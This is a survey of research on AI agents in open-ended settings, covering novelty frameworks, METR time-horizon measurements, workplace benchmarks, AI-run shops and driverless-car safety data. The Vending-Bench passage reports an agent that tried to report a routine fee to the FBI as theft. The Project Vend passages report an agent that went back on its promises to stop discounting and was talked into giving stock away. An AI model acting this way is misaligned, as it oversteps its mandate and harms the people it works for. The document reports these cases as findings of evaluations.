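Epiplexity depends on the learner by definition. It usually increases with computing power, because a stronger learner can find more patterns, but Finzi and colleagues found an exception in rule 54. As they increased the computing budget, their networks at first learned more about the shapes that move across the rows and collide. Beyond a certain budget, the best network applied the rule one step at a time. It no longer needed information about the shapes, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, although the data had not changed.

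In theory, the size of the smallest successful policy and the effort needed to find it are fixed once someone has chosen a programming language and a way of scoring success. But nobody can compute them exactly, and estimates based on existing agents can change quickly when better agents appear. Judged by the performance of the best models, the ARC-AGI-3 games would have seemed nearly impossible in March 2026 and easy by November.

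The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, argues that its scales avoid this problem. Many other methods infer abilities from differences in results across a group of models, so they can't detect an ability that every model in the group has or that none has. Studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models, depending partly on which models they included. A written rubric does not depend on the group, so a better model gets a higher ability rating while the question's rating stays the same.

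This is an advantage, though some of the scales are more stable than others. A puzzle becomes less atypical once people discuss it online. Volume depends on how long people take to complete a task, as do the time horizons that the evaluation organization METR uses to track AI progress. The ADeLe Team also say that the scales will need levels above 5 to distinguish the much more powerful models and agents that have appeared since the first version.

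Even perfectly stable ratings would apply to tasks, not to the world as a whole. The same street can present a level 1 task to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a level 5 task to a driver caught between a closed lane and an ambulance. To give the street a single number, someone would have to decide which tasks to include and how often each comes up.

These limits matter little to a developer deciding whether to use a particular model for a particular job, and a measure based on what success requires is more useful for that decision than a count of states. The limits matter more to the claim that the real world is too complex for AI. Such a measure can help show that a task is too complex for a given agent with a given computing budget, but it can't show that the world has a fixed amount of complexity that no future agent could handle.

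## Classifying novelty and testing how agents respond to it

The measures in the last two sections describe openness by the size of the environment or of the agent that can cope with it. Another approach is to describe the ways an environment can change after an agent's training ends. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took this approach from 2019 to 2023 in its SAIL-ON programme, which also gave rise to Doctor and colleagues' complexity framework. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that SAIL-ON agents had to recover from sudden, unannounced changes by themselves and with little new experience.

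### Eight kinds of novelty

SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels. Applied to driving, the levels that Doctor and colleagues list look like this:

| Level | What is new | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | Road crews start using an unfamiliar type of barrier |
| 2. Agents | People, animals or machines that act | Delivery robots start using the crossings |
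| 3. Actions | Other agents' behaviour | Drivers start flashing their headlights to let others go first |
| 4. Relations | How things stand to one another | The bus lane moves from the kerb to the middle of the road |
| 5. Interactions | How behaviour affects several things | Traffic lights start turning green when a bus approaches |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything | The country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right |
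| 7. Goals | What other agents want | Drivers who used to pass through now circle the block to find parking |
| 8. Events | Chains of changes that no agent brings about | Heavy rain overloads a drain, which floods an underpass an hour later |

Level 6 was renamed "environment" in the final version of the hierarchy. A real situation can belong to several levels at once. At a road closure, the barrier may be a new object, the worker's hand signal may be a new action, and the requirement to follow that signal instead of the painted lines may be a new rule. Novelty at a higher level is not necessarily harder to handle, since a lower speed limit everywhere may be easier for a self-driving car to handle than one strange vehicle.

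### Langley's changing environments

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, a paper for a 2020 conference, starts from a description of the environment and asks which parts of it can change. The description has four parts:

- The setting is space and time, with quantities that vary across them, such as the speed of a current.
- Structures are the objects and agents, including what the agents believe.
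- Processes change structures over time, through physics, agents' actions or perception.
- Constraints are natural laws and other agents' goals and norms.

Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region. Strong currents there change the setting, unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers is a new structure, and chemical reactions that degrade the batteries are a new process. The vehicle has to detect that its observations no longer match its expectations, work out which part of its knowledge is wrong, and repair that part without relearning everything else. Langley assumes that changes last long enough to be worth learning about.

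He also makes testable predictions. One is that agents will recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to interactions and abilities. Another is that a global change, such as thicker water, will do more damage at first than a local one, but that agents will recover from it faster because every movement gives them evidence about it.

### When the world changes and the picture does not

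Langley's scheme produces novelties by applying changes to a description. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) argue that any such scheme is incomplete, because its starting worlds and possible changes together form a closed world. They propose a test for novelty that applies to anything an agent encounters.

Let E be the set of all the states of the world the agent has experienced so far, and let w′ be a new state. A dissimilarity function D gives a number, zero or more, for how much two states differ in ways that matter to the task. The new state is a world novelty if

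min D(w, w′) > δ,

where the minimum runs over every w in E and δ is a threshold that someone has to choose. In other words, even the most similar past state differs from the new one by more than the threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a different dissimilarity function, which compares what the agent's sensors would report.

A change in the world does not always change what an agent observes. Boult and colleagues imagine a version of CartPole with a second cart that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first. If the second cart becomes heavier, the world has changed but the agent's observations have not. They call this an imperceptible novelty. A more dangerous case would be a burst pipe that washes away the soil under a road. A self-driving car's camera would show the same asphalt as the day before until the surface gave way. Observations can also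 change when the world has not, as when a transmission fault garbles the picture of a familiar scene. Better reasoning about camera images would help with the garbled picture but not with the missing soil, which the car could detect only with another sensor.

Boult and colleagues also measure how much worse an agent does than the best possible agent. In their CartPole experiments, an agent that planned with the wrong value for gravity did as well as before across a reasonable range of values, but it did much worse when an unexpected sideways force acted on the cart. So an agent can safely ignore some novelties, and a large change to the world may matter less than a small one.

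This definition needs no list of novelties, but someone still has to choose the variables and the dissimilarity function. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) simplifies the framework and states that it works "as long as the space and measure capture the novelty of interest". Engineers who never thought of the soil would leave it out of their variables, though they could still apply the definition after the road collapsed, when they knew what had changed.

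### How SAIL-ON tested its agents

DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to test them, and kept the novelties secret from the agent teams. In the Monopoly tests, an agent played a tournament of 100 games. The first games followed the usual rules. At some point the testers introduced a novelty that stayed for the rest of the tournament, and the agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. A tournament counted as a correct detection only if the agent's first signal came after the change. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the programme's rules forbade agents to search the simulator's code or data for signs of novelty.

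To measure recovery, the testers divided the agent's performance after the change by the performance of a standard agent before it. If the standard agent wins 65% of games before the change and the tested agent wins 78% after it, the score is 120%. A strong agent can therefore score above 100% without adapting.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that predicts the state of the board from the rules it knows and treats any mismatch as a sign of novelty. Testers tried it on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments. It detected every novelty involving actions or interactions and raised no false alarms. It missed 20% of the hardest relation novelties, because some of them show only when a player does something unusual. For instance, a new rule about building on the green properties,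 which are expensive, has no visible effect until one player owns all of them.

The agent also kept winning after the rules changed. Judging by its scores, it won 92% of games before the easy action novelties and 99% after them, and its largest fall in any category was from 86% to 79%. But Thai and colleagues found that the same agent still won 68% to 76% of games in their own tests without its novelty-handling component, compared with 82% to 90% with it. Skilled play accounted for most of the success, and adaptation added 7 to 17 percentage points. Detecting novelty was also easier than it would be on a real street, because the simulator reports the board exactly and sensor error cannot cause a mismatch.

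Earlier Monopoly agents had more trouble. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports an agent that detected 73.8% of hidden novelties without a false alarm. Another agent, in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), detected between 32% and 90%, depending on the type of novelty. It won 76% of ordinary games but 29% after one group of hard novelties.

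HYDRA, an agent for physical simulations, repairs its own model of the world. In *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) tested it on a three-dimensional CartPole by making the cart ten times heavier after seven rounds. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum. It then searched through small changes to quantities such as mass, gravity and pole length until its predictions matched its observations, and recovered to almost 100% in as few as six rounds. A deep Q-network that kept training fell to about 20% and reached only 40% after 300 rounds.

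In a Minecraft task, the novelty was helpful: breaking down objects yielded more wood than before. HYDRA updated its plans after one round, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. HYDRA took much longer to adjust to stronger gravity in a version of Angry Birds. Mohan and colleagues reported both detection and adaptation for only two of the eight types of novelty in the version of the hierarchy they used.

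Holder and colleagues found, surprisingly, that agents in the programme did not have to detect a novelty accurately to perform well after it, because some ways of playing were robust to the change. Being able to describe a novelty also did not significantly help agents adapt to it. People still did better than AI agents in a separate test with new physics in the Angry Birds simulator.

### Language models under hidden changes

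Language models came too late for most of SAIL-ON, but researchers have since given them similar tests. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that type commands into a computer. Their software, AGNI, examines how GPT-5.5 solved a task, finds something the solution relied on, and changes it. If the solution saved a file in a certain folder, for example, AGNI might make that folder read-only. The instructions stay the same, and AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails and a new one works.

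On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. When Singh and colleagues told the models exactly what had changed, the models regained 71.7% of the loss on average. Strong and weak models differed more in how they responded to the change than in whether they noticed it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated what had already failed.

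AGNI selects changes that break a known solution, so these figures do not show how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. They are better evidence about the effects of training. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks, its success on altered tasks rose from 7% to only 11%. When half of the 8,000 were altered versions of the other half, it rose to 29%, and the model did no worse on ordinary tasks. Because the number of training tasks was the same, this supports the view that variety in training matters. However, AGNI generated the altered tasks for both training and testing, so the result does not show that the benefit extends to other kinds of change.

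*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can discover a hidden rule by experiment and notice when it changes. For example, a model playing a security analyst might have to choose one of four responses to each alert, from mild to drastic, without knowing which details matter. Partway through, one relevant detail stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62, the best results among eight models.

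The hidden change explains only part of the shortfall. Removing it raised scores by 6.2 points on average but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. Letting models see the cases they had already handled raised the average by 9.4 points. As in ARC-AGI-3, some of the difficulty came from a harness that discarded information a person would have remembered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most experiments, 113 per session, but came third, so running more did not guarantee a better score.

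### Novelty that nobody designed

All these tests draw their novelties from a list that someone wrote or a program generated. The objection is that the open world also contains surprises to which nobody could assign a probability beforehand. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) explains that the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Economists call the latter Knightian uncertainty. A shopkeeper can estimate from past sales how much milk will spoil each week, but nobody could have told the shopkeeper's grandparents how likely it was that customers would one day order groceries by phone from a warehouse. The idea is close to Roli and colleagues' claim that nobody can list the possible uses of an object.

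SAIL-ON's secrecy is a partial answer, because it keeps teams from preparing for a particular novelty. But the teams knew the games and the general types of change. Because HYDRA's designers had put mass on the list of quantities it could adjust, HYDRA could discover that the cart was heavier. The Monopoly testers also occasionally released some used novelties to help the teams improve. Xu and Ren call this the trap of developers' experience, in which developers who debug an agent on a problem solve part of it themselves.

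Even if the list of test novelties is kept perfectly secret, an agent's average score on 60 designed novelties predicts its performance on a street only if someone knows how often each kind of novelty occurs there, and under Knightian uncertainty nobody does. Failure is easier to interpret than success, because an agent that can't cope with a read-only folder is unlikely to do better with surprises nobody designed, while an agent that copes with every novelty on the list may still fail at one that isn't on it.

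*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes games in which the rules, rewards, possible actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. In a more drastic change, a backgammon player who has never seen checkers might have to finish the game under the rules of checkers with the same pieces. Agents would train on one game, then face variants of it, and then unrelated games such as poker. They would get only five to ten demonstration runs and no simulator for searching ahead.

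The proposed definition is too broad for its purpose. A game that switches among ten published sets of rules with known odds would satisfy it, although its players would face only risk. Samothrakis and colleagues add the important condition that the agent should not know which games are possible. Their examples no longer meet this condition, since the training data of language models includes the rules of chess variants, poker and backgammon.

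A test that met the condition would need new rules, written by outsiders after the agents' developers had finished their work, and could use each set of rules only once. Changes would have to come in combination, or sometimes not at all, so that agents could not assume there would be exactly one. To separate adaptation from general skill, testers would also need scores from people and from a copy of each agent that could not adapt. ARC-AGI-3 already has unfamiliar rules and a human baseline, but the rules of its games are fixed before play begins.

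The surprises would still be limited to what the outsiders could think of. Hughes and colleagues suggest, in terms they admit are imprecise, that an open-ended system is one that creates Knightian uncertainty for an observer learning from it. A real shop or street is such a system, so testers could run several agents there side by side for months, then judge how each had handled what happened. Such a test would be slow and hard to repeat, and the most serious surprises might never come up during it.

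## Whether skill on well-specified tasks carries over to messy work

Researchers have begun to test agents in real shops and offices, where nobody specifies the whole task beforehand. But most evidence about AI at work still comes from fully specified tasks that a program can grade. People disagree about how well results on these tasks predict performance in ordinary jobs, where instructions leave things out, customers change their minds, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right.

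### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours. Its previous suite had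 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each one. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

An agent then attempts each task six times. For each AI, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the task's human time and p is the AI's chance of finishing it. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If an AI has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, the curve gives it a 35% chance on a four-hour task, 65% on a one-hour task and 80% on a 24-minute task.

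Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

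Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

METR assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their model predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But human time is a useful measure of difficulty only where the two rise together, and nobody can assume that they do for a new kind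 of work.

Another re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined errors in the human times by changing how the analysis treats people who failed. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the third attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. In January, METR (2026) explained that it leaves out failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and accepted that one way of counting them would lengthen the times.

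ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised the AIs' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the human times equally doesn't affect how quickly the horizon grows. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

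### Sixteen kinds of mess

Neither re-analysis changes the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to justify the graph's influence, and cites five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In the tasks, a program scores the result, no other agents take part, resources are plentiful, a single mistake rarely ruins everything, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it.

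Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such differences. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point for each that applied. The factors include a novel situation, an environment that changes by itself, the possibility of an irreversible mistake, a need to coordinate with others in real time, and instructions that leave out how the work will be scored. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

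Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks were harder for AI, even after accounting for task length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates rose at a similar pace over time on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

That second result is some evidence against the view that no algorithm can cope with the open world. If messiness limited what programs can do, progress should have stalled on the messier tasks while the cleaner ones improved. But the test covered only the less messy end of the scale, and a task that scores 8 points may have little in common with one that scores 15. Adding up the points also hides which factors matter. An unexplained scoring rule and a live competitor each add one point, but an engineer would deal with them in completely different ways.

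### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them (METR, 2026).

On November 20, METR published results from a new suite that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little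 more than threefold if it doubles every seven months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the figure of a week is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, a model had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

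Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal gives both findings too and points out that promising work is not necessarily usable. The two findings are compatible if the bar is lower than what METR would need to run an evaluation.

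According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. There are only a few judgement tasks, and a move from one verbal grade to the next can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

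### Tasks from inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), these include some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the company's research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

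OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before METR's update, describes where the performance of the company's coding agents remains uneven. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents working without human help complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

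The difference between those two kinds of task is not simply whether programs can check the work. Engineers can test whether inference software runs faster and still gives the right answers. If agents still fail at most of this work, the reason may be that the code is intricate or the tasks are long.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI's abilities at work. Faisal reports Naam's time horizons at an 80% success rate as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for comparable models are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

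These ratios probably exaggerate the gap in ability. The METR side of the comparison is estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would drastically shorten its 80% horizon. But employees can't remove the impossible tasks before delegating, so the lower figures may still be the better guide to what delegation is like.

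### Paid work in other occupations

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test built from the work of 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, property managers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, each of which takes a person about seven hours. A task might involve using a set of supplied files to produce a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which.

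The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Human judges award these scores, so the improvement extended beyond work that can be marked automatically.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results for the same generation of models. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and small video games. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

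Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2.5% is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The contrast with GDPval is still informative, because in autumn 2025 AI scored almost level with experts on GDPval and close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects were about four times as long and relied much more on video, audio and three-dimensional design. Many submissions failed because a file was corrupt, a video stopped early or part of the requested work was missing. Those failures reflect poor tools and poor checking more than any difficulty with new situations. In both tests, the client's brief and files were complete from the start, and nobody changed the request halfway through.

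### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench in early 2025 to simulate a shop, where suppliers and customers act for their own reasons. An agent starts with $500 and has to run a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock by email and setting prices, while paying a $2 daily fee. None of these decisions is difficult, but the agent has to keep making them sensibly for months of simulated time.

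Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that collapsed, often after it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and the continuing $2 fee as theft, which it tried to report to the FBI. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a harder version that simulates a year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

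In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them below cost. Customers talked it into discounts, which it promised to end and then offered again.

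In the next phase, reported by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and the shop's loss-making weeks nearly stopped. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers could still talk the agent into mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation.

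Models of similar ability beat a person in the simulated shop and lost money in the real one, where customers kept inventing new ways to find the agent's weaknesses. This fits Sutton's argument that the world is bigger than the agent because it contains other agents. But the most effective remedies were a checklist and a record of costs, neither of which required the model to keep changing its weights.

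### Open-ended research

Research is a harder test because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other scientists had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the scientists who had worked on the questions reviewed both results and rejected them.

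Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result shows that agents can carry out experiments without producing research that an expert in the subject accepts. METR's evaluation-design task gave a similar result with different judges.

### What makes messy work harder

Real jobs differ from METR's original tasks in several ways at once. People judge the results more strictly, the agent lacks context, the work takes longer, and feedback is unclear or slow. A low score on a real job does not show which of these differences caused it, so comparisons that change only one of them are more useful.

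METR (2025) ran an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. Even the code that passed typically needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, mostly to add tests and documentation or to tidy it up.

The code was the same both times, so only the grading can explain the difference. This is the best controlled of these comparisons, though it is small and used an old model. Automatic tests cover a small world in Savage's sense, and maintainers also care about things outside it. But a program could do everything on the maintainers' list. The result fits the view that training is too narrow, since learning from automatic rewards gives agents little incentive to write documentation that no reward measures.

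Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't yet know the project. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon may save an experienced employee much less than a day.

OpenAI tested how missing context affects an AI by cutting the GDPval instructions to about 42% of their length, so the model had to work out more for itself. GPT-5 did worse. The maintainers' advantage came from months of working with the code, which supports Sutton and Javed's view that agents have to keep learning on the job. But GPT-5 lost its advantage when OpenAI deleted text, so at least some of the context that matters in office work can be supplied in a written note.

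Long tasks seem to be harder for agents partly because they are more likely to contain a step the agent can't do at all. If agents failed because small errors steadily built up, their success rate would fall more steeply with task length than it does. An agent that finishes 80% of 16-minute tasks, and has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute, should finish only about 8% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The 16 minutes is an adjusted estimate and the two figures may cover different mixtures of work, but the difference is too large for a steady build-up of errors to be a good explanation. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks are also evidence against it, because GPT-5 succeeds every time on some two-hour tasks and fails every time on others, which random slips would not produce.

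Vending-Bench comes closer to isolating the effect of duration, since the decisions on day 200 are no harder than those on day 2. Agents did break down over time, but Andon Labs found no clear link between the breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them. The agents also had to notice when something they believed about the shop was no longer true, an ability SAIL-ON tested with hidden rule changes.

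**Unclear or slow feedback.** Models do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task is short and everything needed is on the page, so neither duration nor missing context explains the gap. The remaining explanation is that the task takes judgement in a subject with no answer key. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a test of this kind from the nonprofit Redwood Research, which compares a model's scores for more than a thousand arguments with those given by experts. One weakness of this design is that a model that disagrees with the experts loses marks even when it is right.

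The usual explanation for the models' weakness at messy work is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody can quickly calculate one for a research direction or a philosophical argument. Todd replies that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He argues that some tasks are easier to check than others, that the standard training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. If the trend since 2023 on Redwood's test continued, models would match experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

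Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The 16% completion rate on the legal tasks is also far below what an employer would accept from a lawyer. But the scores are rising quickly, which suggests that slow feedback delays progress on messy work without stopping it. This fits the views that treat the gap as a matter of degree.

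## Driving and robots in the physical world

People can usually correct a bad memo or a broken program before it does much harm, but cars and robots have to act in time, can injure people or damage objects, and can't reset the situation after a mistake. Driving offers the most evidence because driverless cars have carried passengers through ordinary traffic for several years.

### Rare events on the road

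Engineers say that driving has a long tail, meaning a large number of situations that are each rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress in the lane or a loose horse, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year will meet about one unusual event a year but wait about 7,700 years, on average, for any particular kind. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will meet 400 a week, and each particular kind about twice a year.

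By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On the assumptions above, its cars would have met each kind of event 2.7 times on average and missed about 7% of the kinds. If its engineers had fixed every problem the cars met, only about 7% of later events would be unfamiliar.

If there are instead a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, a car still meets an unusual event every 10,000 miles. But in 271.3 million miles the fleet would meet fewer than 3% of the kinds, so fixing all of those would leave more than 97% of later unusual events unfamiliar. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, raised this possibility in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If the tail is heavy enough, a company may never make its cars safe enough just by driving them and fixing the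 failures it finds.

A company can estimate which case it is in by counting the unusual events whose kind it has seen only once. Their share of all its unusual events is roughly the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. That share would be about 7% in the first case and 97% in the second. However, the estimate depends on what the engineers count as one kind. The tail is longer if they treat a mattress and a sofa in the lane as different kinds than if they treat both as large obstacles.

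*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that rare problems in the real world differ so much from one another that fixing one won't fix the rest. But a car needs far fewer responses than there are events. A car that slows down and steers around anything large and solid can deal with a sofa in the road without having met one before. Rare events are a barrier only to the extent that they need separate solutions.

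In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who run the driving-systems company Mobileye, take a middle position. They argue that more data and larger models help but reduce errors in rare, dangerous situations too slowly. They propose a software agent that looks for failures as a separate job from fixing them. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* adds that two drivers can take different paths through a complicated junction and both be right, so examples of a rare situation may conflict as well as be few.

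### Waymo's record in 2026

In five metropolitan areas, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of an expected 1,023. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The cars did best at intersections, where they had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

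The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides independent support. The research institute, which US insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the same study found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than people's.

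These results cover a limited part of driving. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities where it operates get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads already mapped. The cars have also driven too few miles to support much of a conclusion about deaths. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

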